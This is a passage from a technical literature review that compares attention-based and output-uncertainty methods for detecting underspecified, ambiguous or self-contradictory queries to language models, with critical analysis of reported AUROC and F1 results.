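When Abrini and Chetouani left PaliGemma unchanged and trained only the CNN, the best F1 was 0.726, at layer 14, and the last layer's was 0.596. These scores overstate how well the detector works, because flagging everything can produce a fairly high F1. Gemma 3 4B called every instruction ambiguous and still scored 0.655 on the test set. If the layer comparison used similarly balanced data, PaliGemma's original attention contained only modest information about ambiguity. The F1 of 0.846 came from fine-tuning layer 14 together with the CNN, so much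 of that result shows that a model can learn to express ambiguity in its attention.

The detector also transferred less well to real photographs than the F1 scores suggest. Its error rate rose from 15 to 27 per cent. It caught 87 per cent of the ambiguous instructions, but its precision of 0.68 implies that it also flagged about 41 per cent of the clear ones, and a robot that relied on it would ask an unnecessary question each time.

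Abrini and Chetouani don't report a text-only classifier. In the simulated scenes it would probably do badly, since clear and ambiguous instructions follow the same template, and "get the apple" can be either, depending on the scene. It might do better than chance if some objects were duplicated more often than others. On the photographs, a clear instruction may need extra words such as "red" or "on the right", so just counting words could work fairly well.

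The CNN may have learned another shortcut that is harder to rule out, counting the objects that match the instruction. The simulated data include no instructions like "Get both apples", which isn't ambiguous but should also produce two peaks. Counting may be enough for a robot that fetches one object at a time, but it wouldn't show that PaliGemma had registered a conflict between the number of matches and the singular "the apple".

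The method also handles missing information poorly. If there is no apple on the table, PaliGemma might spread its attention almost evenly, with patch weights between 0.0009 and 0.0011. Stretching the map would make those weights range from 0 to 1. The earlier rescaling also removes any change in the total attention on the image, which might otherwise show that the model had not found an apple.

We also can't treat the robot's clarifying question as a sign that the model has recognised an underspecified query. Abrini and Chetouani train separate sets of added parameters for dialogue and detection, and in their design the detector's output determines whether the robot asks. They tested the dialogue model by giving it finished conversations and asking it to locate the object. It succeeded in 75.7 per cent of cases, against 71.2 per cent for an earlier system called TiO, but this test doesn't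 measure whether it asks at the right time.

### Evidence missing from the image

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied images that contain too little evidence. They paired questions from ten fields with a matching image, an unrelated image from the same field, an unrelated image from another field, or a blank image, for a total of 19,004 cases. Their main detector uses CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, to measure how similar the image patches become to the question from layer to layer, without examining the answering model.

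The CLIP detector correctly labelled 83.5 per cent of the cases as related, unrelated or blank. It wrongly let through 7.5 per cent of all inputs, which is one in ten of the cases it should have stopped, since three quarters of the inputs had an unrelated or blank image. Miah and colleagues also tried ratios of attention to the image and found them useful for diagnosis but unreliable as detectors on their own.

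The CLIP result shows that good detection doesn't imply recognition, since a separate model can detect missing evidence whether or not the answering model has recognised that it is missing. A text-only classifier could do the same for a word problem with a missing figure. Unrelated images are also easier to detect than a missing premise, for the same reason that random documents were easier to detect than relevant but off-target ones in the earlier work on attention to the first token.

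An image can be relevant to a question but lack the information needed to answer it. In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026), Kim, Song and Lim tested InstructBLIP, an image-and-text model, on 2,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. They masked the object relevant to each question and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell. It fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when they masked a random area of the same size, so the answers did depend on the relevant object. But the size of the fall was no better than guessing at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones (AUROC 0.500).

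Kim and colleagues' distinction between relying on evidence and having enough of it also applies to attention, although they didn't measure attention weights. When the van problem omits the van's capacity, a model may rely heavily on "three quarters full" because any correct solution would use it, but the problem still can't be solved without the capacity.

The AUROC itself is weak evidence about attention, because the other signals also failed. Output confidence reached only 0.539, and probes on InstructBLIP's internal vectors did no better, so the labels or the model may be at fault. The dataset also counts a question as unanswerable if it is hard to understand or requires specialist knowledge, so its labels cover more than underspecified queries.

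### Vague words in software requirements

The requirement "The system shall process user requests quickly" doesn't specify how quickly. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) uses attention to select words such as "quickly" for further questioning. The first stage uses BERT, a small model that processes whole sentences but is not designed to write answers. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then writes out the assumption behind each selected word and drafts a question for an analyst. Later stages classify the assumptions and rewrite the requirement using the analyst's answers.

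The first stage scores every word $w$ except stop words:

$$H(w) = -\sum_{i \in \text{layers}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{heads}} \alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the average attention weight that head $j$ in layer $i$ gives to the word. HiddenLens flags words that score above 60 per cent of the highest score in the sentence, and its pseudocode sets a limit of four flagged words.

Singh and colleagues reason that BERT's attention is more evenly spread when a word is underspecified. The matched-prompt experiments by Takmaz and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues provide little support for that premise.

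The formula doesn't measure the spread anyway. Attention entropy adds up terms over the tokens that a head attends to, but this formula adds them up over layers and heads for one word. As long as the weights are below about 0.37, each term rises with the weight, so the score mostly reflects how much attention the word receives. If every head gives the top word a weight of 0.08 and another word 0.04, each head contributes 0.20 to the top word's score and 0.13 to the other's (with natural logarithms). The second word would reach 64 per cent of the top score, and HiddenLens would flag it.

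The threshold causes a separate problem. It is set at 60 per cent of the highest score, so the word with that score is always flagged. One of HiddenLens's own rewritten requirements gives a limit of 200 milliseconds under normal load and 500 under peak load, yet the first stage would still flag at least one word in it. The pseudocode includes a step for requirements with no ambiguous words, but that step would practically never run. The first stage can rank words within a requirement, but it can't be used to determine whether the requirement is underspecified.

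Singh and colleagues didn't validate this stage on its own, for example by comparing the flagged words with words that people consider vague. Their only relevant comparison is between Llama with and without the attention filter, using a simple prompt. The filter raised the F1 for finding hidden assumptions from 0.62 to 0.65. Recall rose from 0.61 to 0.64, or about four more assumptions if the test set contains 15 per cent of the 847 in the full dataset. Better prompting raised the F1 much more, to 0.79.

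Even the small gain may not come from attention. A list of random content words could also help Llama by making it process the sentence in more detail. A better control would replace the attention scores with a fixed list of vague words and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Singh and colleagues report an F1 of 0.46 for a keyword system, but that system attaches prewritten assumptions to the words it finds. It may have scored lower because those assumptions were too generic, even if it picked the right words.

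A sample run gives some reason to doubt the filter. The input describes a "Hospital Patient Management System" and includes the words "efficiently" and "regularly", both of which Singh and colleagues list as vague. The final text keeps both words, but replaces "Management" in the system's name with a phrase about archiving patient data. Llama also helped choose what to question, so the attention scores may not be the cause.

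Singh and colleagues define a hidden assumption as something that a correct program needs but the requirement doesn't state, and they point out that nothing in the wording marks its absence. The method scores words that are present, so it can find such an assumption only if one of them happens to hint at it. Even a perfect selection by BERT would not show that Llama, which does the later reasoning, had recognised anything.

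### Conflict between a passage and the model's memory

A passage may name a company's new head while the model remembers the old one. Contrastive decoding can make the model follow the passage. It computes the probability of each next word with and without the passage, then boosts words that the passage makes more likely. This can reduce accuracy when there is no conflict, so Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, try to predict the conflict and apply the correction only where needed.

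For each head, the predictor computes a score $S$, equal to one minus the lookback ratio. A single-layer classifier uses all heads' scores to predict whether the passage conflicts with the model's memory. Computing the score requires generated tokens, so the predictor can't assess the query until the model has written at least part of an answer, and the wording and length of that answer may affect the prediction.

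Zhou and colleagues call $S$ "contextual fidelity" and associate a high value with an answer that follows the passage, but in the printed formula $S$ rises when the model attends less to the passage. The classifier can learn to use the score in either direction, but the later correction step always weakens the correction as the average of $S$ rises. With the printed formula, it would correct least where the model attends least to the passage, so the formula may contain a mistake.

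To test the predictor, Zhou and colleagues built ConflictKG, a set of 4,466 examples. They took facts from the Wikidata knowledge base, replaced some answers with similar ones, and had a language model write passages around the original and altered facts. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B:

| How the system decides when to correct | Conflict predictions correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
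| Never corrects | not applicable | 66.0% |
| At random | 50% | 71.5% |
| Classifier on internal vectors, layer 32 | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Classifier on internal vectors, layer 16 | 76.5% | 77.8% |
| Always corrects | not applicable | 78.6% |
| Classifier on attention | 84.7% | 81.1% |
| Classifier on attention, trained on NQ-Swap | not reported | 76.9% |

Here the classifier using attention did better than those using the model's internal vectors, which is encouraging for attention-based detection. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the attention classifier uses all 32 layers and each of the others uses one. A classifier that combines vectors from several layers would be a stronger baseline.

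The benefit also depended on the training data. NQ-Swap poses a similar problem because names in its passages have been swapped. After training on NQ-Swap, the system answered fewer ConflictKG questions correctly than when it corrected every answer. Zhou and colleagues say the transferred system still beats existing methods, but it scored 76.9 per cent on ConflictKG, slightly below the 77.5 per cent for standard contrastive decoding.

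The attention classifier may be partly detecting wrong answers rather than conflicts. On passages without a conflict, ordinary decoding got 78.1 per cent right and corrected decoding got 83.2 per cent. A perfect conflict predictor would send all of these passages to ordinary decoding and score 78.1 per cent, but the actual system scored 87.3 per cent. If it used the same two decoding methods, it must have sent some of these passages to corrected decoding by mistake, and mostly ones that ordinary decoding would have answered wrongly.

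A classifier that predicts conflict from attention maps could also be detecting whether the model used the passage. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) reports an average AUROC above 0.99 for a logistic regression that predicts context use from attention ratios. Context use is a property of the answer, but it would help to predict conflict, because Llama 2 7B answered only 53.8 per cent of the conflict questions correctly without help, and many of the failures were presumably answers from memory.

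This might explain how the classifier succeeds on the kind of conflict for which Bae and colleagues found attention maps uninformative. A weighted combination of a thousand heads can also contain information that isn't visible in a map. But there is little sign that models attend more to conflicting text by default. In an example from *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B's attention weights were about 0.14 to 0.23 for passages tagged as conflicting and 0.15 to 0.21 for other context. The weights for the tagged passages rose to between 0.31 and 0.61 only after training that explicitly rewarded attention to them, so training created much of the pattern, as it did with CLUE.

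Zhou and colleagues don't report a text-only or length-only baseline. An altered fact may produce an odd combination of names and dates, which a separate language model could detect from the text alone. Passage length could also affect the result, because the average attention weight per context token tends to fall in longer passages. Without these controls, the 84.7 per cent result shows that Llama 2's attention contains information that predicts the conflict label, but not that Llama 2 registered a conflict. The improvement in final answers doesn't show that Llama 2 registered one either, since the external classifier decides when to apply the correction.

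The predictor also does not work for the contradictory van problem, where both figures are in the prompt. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the context, $S$ is the same whether all of that goes to "40" or 0.3 goes to "40" and 0.3 to "48".

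## How well output-based uncertainty detects underspecified queries

An attention detector is worth building only if it catches underspecified queries that the model's output doesn't already reveal. How much the output reveals depends on the defect. When a passage lacks the answer, the spread of a model's answers detects this with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78. On the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, similar measures mostly have an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.6, and methods that add clarifications reach up to about 0.67.

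### Certainty that rests on an assumption

Output-based scores can miss an underspecified query because a model that fills the gap with the same assumption every time looks certain. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a geometry question about the probability that three points are all closer to each other than the radius of a circle. The question doesn't specify how to choose the points or measure distance. If the points are chosen uniformly at random around the circle, the probability is 1/12 (about 0.083) for straight-line distances and $3/(4\pi^2)$ (about 0.076) for distances along the circle.

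Gu and colleagues compared the token entropy of three versions of a reasoning model on this question:

| Version | Reply | Mean token entropy (nats) | Tokens above 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Answers | 0.261 | 8.3% |
| Rewarded for abstaining when a premise is missing | Answers | 0.233 | 5.7% |
| Also trained to judge answerability before solving | Abstains | 0.672 | 29.7% |

The first two versions assumed the usual contest setup and started calculating. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model confidently filled in the missing premises because it had seen many similar puzzles.

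Token entropy is particularly prone to this failure, because it measures uncertainty about each token given the tokens already written. Once the model has stated an assumption, the rest of the calculation may be quite predictable. Even one extra bit of entropy at the token that introduces the assumption would raise the mean over a 384-token reply by less than 0.003 bits.

Across two benchmarks, mean entropy on underspecified queries was 0.36 nats for the original model and 0.63 for the third version. Without the same figures for complete queries, we can't tell whether entropy works as a detector after training. A refusal can describe the missing details in many ways, which raises entropy whether or not the model has recognised that the query is underspecified.

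Sampling several answers doesn't help detect an underspecified query if every answer makes the same assumption. Using different models may help, but only if their assumptions differ, and models trained on similar text probably share many of them. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) have several models answer a query and use the semantic entropy of the answers to decide whether to ask the user for more information. Yang, Zhao and Dou found that some queries still get consistent answers when essential information is missing.

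Yang and colleagues therefore add a model that checks whether the query itself is complete, and another that resolves disagreements between this check and the entropy. With five models, one dissenting answer gives an entropy of 0.50 nats, above the paper's threshold of 0.45, so a single model's mistake on a clear question could also trigger a request for clarification.

### Early results

Early attempts to detect ambiguity from outputs had little success. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached 58 per cent accuracy at spotting ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, compared with the 53 per cent they would have reached by labelling every question ambiguous.

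In 2024, Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle published DUST, a dataset of underspecified sentences and more specific counterparts. They found that perplexity, which rises with a model's average surprisal per token, did not distinguish the two. This isn't very surprising, because perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, and "It left three quarters full" is as ordinary a sentence as "The morning van left three quarters full". The test also used the probability of the sentence itself, so it is weak evidence about scores computed from answers.

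### Removing a passage in steps

A more direct test is to remove information gradually and see whether uncertainty rises. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) takes this idea from multiple imputation, a statistical method for incomplete data. A statistician fills each gap several times with different plausible values, and the variation between the completed datasets shows how much the missing data matter. Filling a gap with the same value every time, much as the model did in the geometry example, hides that uncertainty.

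The experiment used 400 questions from SQuAD, the predecessor of SQuAD 2.0. Every question in SQuAD comes with a paragraph that contains the answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each question ten times with the full paragraph, with the first 50, 30 or 10 per cent of it, and with no paragraph. From the ten short answers, van Buuren computed confidence, which is the share of the most common answer, and response entropy, which is the entropy over the different answers.

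Entropy rose steadily as the paragraph shrank, and was about 80 per cent lower with the full paragraph than without it. Confidence fell much more slowly. On 148 questions that depended heavily on the paragraph, accuracy fell to 5 per cent, but confidence fell only to 52 per cent.

Confidence and entropy differ because confidence does not depend on how the other answers are distributed. If five of ten answers agree and the other five also agree with each other, confidence is 0.5 and entropy is 0.69 nats. If the other five are all different, confidence is still 0.5, but entropy rises to 1.50 nats.

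With half of the paragraph, entropy explained 24 per cent of the variation in accuracy across questions, a modest advantage over confidence, which explained 19 per cent. The result for the 148 questions also partly reflects how they were chosen, because van Buuren selected them in part for high entropy without the paragraph. The full sample showed the same pattern more weakly.

In 41 of the 400 cases, the model was right with the paragraph but gave the same wrong answer nearly every time without it. For example, one question asked what "AFC" stands for. The paragraph was about American football, so the correct answer was "American Football Conference", but without the paragraph the model answered "Asian Football Confederation". Entropy was close to zero, although the abbreviation alone doesn't determine the answer.

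In another 54 cases, the model gave the right answer with or without the paragraph, so low entropy was appropriate. Removing a paragraph therefore doesn't always create a problem for the model to detect. The experiment shows how well entropy tracks accuracy as text is removed, but it doesn't give an AUROC for separating complete queries from underspecified ones.

### Separating the query's uncertainty from the model's

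To find out how much of the entropy comes from the query and how much from the model, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, add clarifications. One model writes several plausible clarifications of the query, and the answering model then answers each clarified version. If $p_k$ is the distribution of answers to version $k$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all $K$ versions, then

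$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy within a version. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the answers change from one version to another. Here is how it works for the van problem with two clarified versions:

| Query | Answers to the two versions | Total (bits) | Within versions | Between versions |
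|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30 to both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete, but the model is unsure how to calculate | 30 or 10, equally often, to both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 30 for the morning van, 48 for the evening van | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ambiguous, with a different mistake in 10 per cent of the answers to each version | Mostly 30 and 48 | 1.47 | 0.47 | 1 |

The second and third rows have the same total entropy, but the user can resolve the problem only in the third. The method can also expose a hidden assumption. If a model always takes "It" to mean the morning van, its answers still change when the clarifications name each van in turn, so the second term is 1 bit even though the model's ordinary entropy is zero.

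Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, extend this to several answering models. Let $q_{z,\theta}$ be the answers of model $\theta$ to clarified version $z$, $q_\theta$ that model's average over the versions, and $q$ the average over all models and versions. The total uncertainty then has three parts:

$$H(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(q_{z,\theta})]}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q_{z,\theta}\,\|\,q_\theta)]}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta\,\|\,q)]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

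Specification uncertainty measures how much each model's answers depend on the clarification, and so how much asking the user would help. Epistemic uncertainty measures disagreement between the models. If one model answers 30 to every clarified version of the query and another answers 10, the full one bit of uncertainty is epistemic, and a better model could remove it. Residual uncertainty is what would remain after clarifying the query and improving the model.

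Hou and colleagues instead call all uncertainty that remains after clarification epistemic, meaning it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Vashurin and colleagues object that an outcome can be random even when the question is clear. For example, nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, so calling that uncertainty epistemic would imply that even a perfect model needs improving. They accept Hou and colleagues' interpretation when a clarified question has only one possible outcome. Most questions in these tests are meant to have only one, so the remaining uncertainty probably largely reflects the model's mistakes.

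### Does the decomposition detect the defect?

Vashurin and colleagues tested missing information on CoQAR-U, a set of 1,000 questions about passages. They used each passage both intact and with the phrase containing the key information deleted. They tested ambiguity on 1,971 AmbigQA questions without passages, of which 1,141 were ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote five clarifications for each query, and every answering model gave ten answers to each clarified version.

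They used three groups of answering models. Two consisted of fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model (E2B or E4B), and the third mixed four different models. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the underspecified queries:

| Score | Missing: E2B | Missing: E4B | Missing: mixed | Ambiguous: E2B | Ambiguous: E4B | Ambiguous: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
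| Residual | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Epistemic | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Total, without clarifications | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Total uncertainty measured without clarifications detected missing information nearly as well as the specification term. When the key phrase is missing, models apparently guess, and their guesses vary enough to reveal the problem. An attention score would have to beat this fairly strong baseline.

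On AmbigQA, the total without clarifications was no better than chance. This could be because models sometimes settle on one reading of an ambiguous question, which lowers their entropy, and sometimes don't know the answer to a clear one, which raises it. The specification term did better, but its best results came from the Gemma models, which Vashurin and colleagues had fine-tuned on AmbigQA. The mixed group reached only 0.60.

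The same total detected wrong answers to the clear AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84, although it was useless for detecting ambiguity. The specification term was worse at detecting errors in every group, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.72.

It isn't clear how much of the specification result is due to the answering models. Luna is far more capable than the small Gemma models. If Luna writes five different completions for a damaged passage and five similar ones for an intact passage, the answers will vary more for the damaged passage, whether or not the smaller models detected the damage. Vashurin and colleagues' main comparison omits the obvious baseline of asking Luna directly whether the query is underspecified.

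The method also moves the risk of a hidden assumption to the model that writes the clarifications. If all five clarifications take "It" to mean the morning van, the specification term is zero again. Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that too little variety in the clarifications leads to underestimates and that implausible clarifications lead to overestimates. They argue that the method needs some model of what the user might mean, because the distribution of answers to the original query doesn't determine how much of its entropy comes from underspecification. For example, the ambiguous van problem and a complete problem with an unreliable calculation can both produce an even split between two answers.

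The approach also gave the best result for speech and images. When Vashurin and colleagues turned the CoQAR-U passages into speech, the specification term scored 0.77 and the total without clarifications scored 0.74. With images, the task was to distinguish masks covering 30 per cent from masks covering 10 per cent. The specification term scored 0.66 on one dataset and 0.69 on another, compared with 0.53 and 0.58 for the total. But a larger mask doesn't necessarily cover what the question is about, so the image labels are only a rough indication of whether the information needed to answer is missing.

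### Finding the unclear phrase

A user who learns only that a query is unclear still has to work out what to change. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* presents ShaQ, which attributes the uncertainty to individual phrases in the query. A language model picks out ambiguous phrases, and ShaQ then clarifies them separately and in combination.

Clarifying one phrase can also clarify another. In "a man in a suit walks into a bank", learning that the man is a robber also suggests that the bank isn't a riverbank. If clarifying either phrase removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty, the first one clarified gets all the credit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each phrase's credit over both orders, which gives each phrase 0.5 bits.

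By construction, these values add up to the between-version uncertainty that Hou and colleagues defined. Dividing that uncertainty among phrases can't improve a detector that uses the sum, so any improvement must come from generating the clarifications phrase by phrase.

On AmbigQA with GPT-4, ShaQ reached an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.61 for Hou and colleagues' method and 0.57 for semantic entropy. ShaQ's lead over Hou and colleagues' method shrank to 0.01 and 0.03 with two Gemini models, and with GPT-5.4 mini ShaQ scored slightly lower, at 0.64 against 0.65.

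The difference was much larger on AmbiEnt, a dataset for testing whether models can judge if one sentence follows from another, which includes cases where the answer depends on the reading. With GPT-5.4 mini, ShaQ reached 0.78, Hou and colleagues' method 0.55, and semantic entropy 0.58. On inputs with at least two suspect phrases, ShaQ's AUROC was 0.80. ShaQ first prompts a model to find ambiguous phrases, so here too the model may recognise some of the ambiguity before ShaQ measures uncertainty.

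### Changing the wording without interpreting it

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is by a different team from the one that ranked search results. It argues against having a model rewrite the query, because a model must interpret a question to paraphrase it, and every paraphrase may then carry the same interpretation. The researchers instead make small mechanical changes, such as swapping in a synonym, expanding "Who's" to "Who is", or replacing "Who" with "Which person". They then pool the answers to the original and altered questions and measure how much those answers disagree.

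A second version uses the model's internal signals, such as gradients, to choose which words to change. Attention scores were less reliable for this in preliminary tests.

The table shows the range of AUROC scores across three models. Abg-CoQA questions are about a passage, and the AmbigQA questions here come with a Wikipedia passage.

| Method | Abg-CoQA | AmbigQA with a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the question is ambiguous | 0.51–0.54 | 0.50–0.55 |
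| Semantic entropy | 0.49–0.56 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Mechanical changes | 0.62–0.65 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Changes to words chosen from internal signals | 0.58–0.63 | 0.53–0.56 |

The mechanical changes helped consistently on Abg-CoQA, but the sample had only 100 questions of each kind, so an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04. On AmbigQA, the same changes gave an AUROC of 0.63 with Qwen3 4B but results close to chance with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B.

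A model that firmly assumes one reading should keep it after most of these edits. Replacing "crates" with "boxes" gives a model no reason to reconsider which van "It" refers to. The number of possible edits also depends on the question's wording, and a larger pool of answers can contain more disagreement. Chen and colleagues could check for this effect by pooling the same number of answers for every question.

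### Ambiguity makes errors harder to predict

Ambiguity also makes uncertainty scores less useful for their usual purpose, finding wrong answers. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that the error rate went from low to high as uncertainty rose on clear questions, but changed much less on ambiguous ones. This is because several answers to an ambiguous question can be right, so disagreement among them needn't mean that any is wrong.

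They then trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and one for clear questions, and combined them using either reference labels or a classifier's estimate of ambiguity. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3 14B. The scores measure how well rejecting the most doubtful answers first would work, where 0 matches rejecting at random and 1 is perfect. The mutual information score is based on how much a model's answers change when its prompt includes its earlier answers.

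| Dataset and uncertainty score | Uncertainty alone | With reference labels | With estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Oddly, the estimates often did better than the labels they were trained to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Another possible explanation is that the ambiguity classifier's estimates contain other information about uncertainty that the single score lacks. The mutual information result on TriviaQA supports this explanation, because the reference labels didn't help but the estimates nearly tripled the score. When the error predictor already had all six scores, adding ambiguity raised the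 result on AmbigQA by only about 0.02. Treating ambiguous questions separately may therefore help less than the largest gains suggest.

The uncertainty scores detected ambiguity poorly. With Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, all six had an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55. Simple classifiers trained on the same model's internal vectors reached 0.71 and 0.73, so those vectors contained information about ambiguity that the scores did not capture. On TriviaQA, where another language model had supplied the ambiguity labels, the classifiers reached only 0.54 and 0.56 and had no advantage over the output-based scores.

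## Attention and output uncertainty compared on the same tasks

Several studies have computed attention scores and output-based scores on the same questions, but nearly all tried to predict wrong or unsupported answers. Liang and colleagues list about fifty uncertainty methods that work on the meaning of a model's replies, and only one, Hou and colleagues' clarification method, targets underspecification. A score that predicts wrong answers well might also detect underspecified queries, but we can't assume it does. Testing this would require a set with both complete and underspecified queries, and the score would have to rise for the underspecified ones even when the model happens to give the expected answer.

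### Trained classifiers and untrained baselines

Lookback Lens (2024), by Chuang and colleagues, is the usual starting point. Its attention-based detector of unsupported content transferred well from question answering to summaries. But it only narrowly beat classifiers trained on the model's hidden vectors, and Chuang and colleagues describe the two as about equally effective. The other main baseline was a separate model that checks whether one text follows from another. Neither baseline is an uncertainty score computed from the output, so the comparison shows that attention summarises the model's internals compactly, but not whether it works better than output uncertainty. The labels also mark unsupported content, not underspecified queries. A model that responds to an underspecified query by asking for the morning van's capacity has written nothing unsupported.

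van Dijk compares a classifier on attention divergence with output-based scores. The table shows some of the AUROCs for predicting correct answers from Mistral 7B on HotpotQA:

| Method | Needs labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention divergence | Yes | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement among sampled answers) | No | 0.70 |
| Maximum token entropy | No | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.55 |

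Differences in prompts, questions or marking could account for part of the 0.08 lead over semantic entropy, because van Dijk took the baseline figures from another paper instead of rerunning the methods. The attention classifier also had the advantage of learning from labelled answers, which the baselines did not use. Against other trained classifiers, the results were mixed. On TriviaQA, attention divergence scored 0.835 with Llama 3.2 3B, and a classifier on hidden vectors scored 0.850. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, attention led by 0.906 to 0.823, but that test used only 216 examples.

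A fairer comparison gives every signal the same training. Liang and colleagues did this for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They began with features of 20 sampled answers grouped by meaning, then added token probabilities, then hidden vectors, and finally the separate outputs of the attention heads and MLPs. At each stage they trained a new classifier to predict correct answers. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

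| Features available to the classifier | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.879 | 0.908 | 0.787 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.890 | 0.911 | 0.792 |
| Plus hidden vectors | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.793 |
| Plus outputs of heads and MLPs | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.794 |

The last step added about 0.003 at most. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular entities, it lowered one model's score from 0.965 to 0.960, probably because of overfitting. Most of what the classifier could learn about correctness was already in the outputs, and most of the rest was in the hidden vectors. A classifier trained on outputs here also did better on TriviaQA than van Dijk's attention classifier, though the two studies used different models and set-ups.

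In theory, looking further inside the model should help, because the outputs of all its components add up to the hidden vector, which determines the token probabilities. A full record of the component outputs therefore contains all the information in the token probabilities. Liang and colleagues point out that a particular classifier may not be able to use the extra information. The argument also doesn't cover a detector that uses only attention weights. Attention weights don't determine a head's output without the value vectors, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to match token probabilities on their own.

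The hidden vectors helped most with errors that the model made confidently, and a model that silently assumes a capacity for the van could make such an error. Among the untrained scores that Liang and colleagues tested, a stripped-down version of RAUQ fell furthest below the classifier trained on the same kind of information, while semantic entropy came close to its corresponding classifier. This version of RAUQ kept only one attention head per layer, so it was bound to lose a lot. The result still suggests that a simple attention formula recovers less of the available signal than a simple output formula does.

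All three datasets mostly test knowledge, apparently without supporting passages. Attention to the context may well matter more in tasks that include such passages.

### More concentrated attention in wrong answers

Van Dijk found extreme concentration of attention more often in wrong answers than in right ones, although one might expect an uncertain model to spread its attention widely because it has not found what it needs. For each answer, van Dijk took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence from uniform attention, which rises with concentration. Right and wrong answers differed more at each higher percentile.

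The link between concentrated attention and wrong answers isn't a simple rule. The classifier used each head's average over the answer, and replacing the average with the maximum lowered its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.858 to 0.795, so the extremes can't be the whole signal. van Dijk takes the drop as evidence that consistently diffuse attention matters, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that wrong answers have more concentrated attention. Both may be true of different heads, since a classifier can give one head a positive coefficient and another a negative one.

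Length could also contribute to the gap at the top end. Many heads put nearly all their attention on the first token, and the divergence of these heads rises as the text gets longer. Van Dijk found that length was at most weakly related to wrong answers, so length doesn't explain the classifier's overall performance, but a weak relationship might be enough to shift the top one per cent.

Even if the effect is real, it has at least two possible explanations. The model may attend too much to misleading tokens, as van Dijk suggests, or heads that find no match may attend to the first token by default. Recomputing the score without the first token would be an easy way to tell these apart.

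The score from the prompt alone is the most relevant to recognition, but it was the weakest, at 0.77 against 0.87 for the answer alone. Pooling the two gave 0.82, so adding the prompt tokens weakened the signal from the answer. The entropy of the first answer token would be a good comparison for the prompt score, because it is also available after one pass over the prompt.

### Wrong answers when the passage is defective

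Hajji and colleagues come closer to the question of underspecified queries, because they separate two kinds of hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the model's training data don't support, such as invented details about a company that never existed. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied context or goes beyond it. They tested intrinsic hallucinations on three sets:

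- unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, where information is missing
- questions from FaithEval, a benchmark of faithfulness to the context, whose passages contradict themselves
- questions from FaithEval whose passages contradict real-world knowledge

The questions in the third set have an answer in the passage, so they are not underspecified.

Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic hallucinations. On the intrinsic sets it did poorly, and RAUQ variants that average attention over the input or over all earlier tokens did best. Hajji and colleagues suggest that contradictory inputs lead to consistent answers, which would keep semantic entropy low. They show most of these results as charts. Only the self-contradictory passages have a table of their own, for Qwen 2.5 7B:

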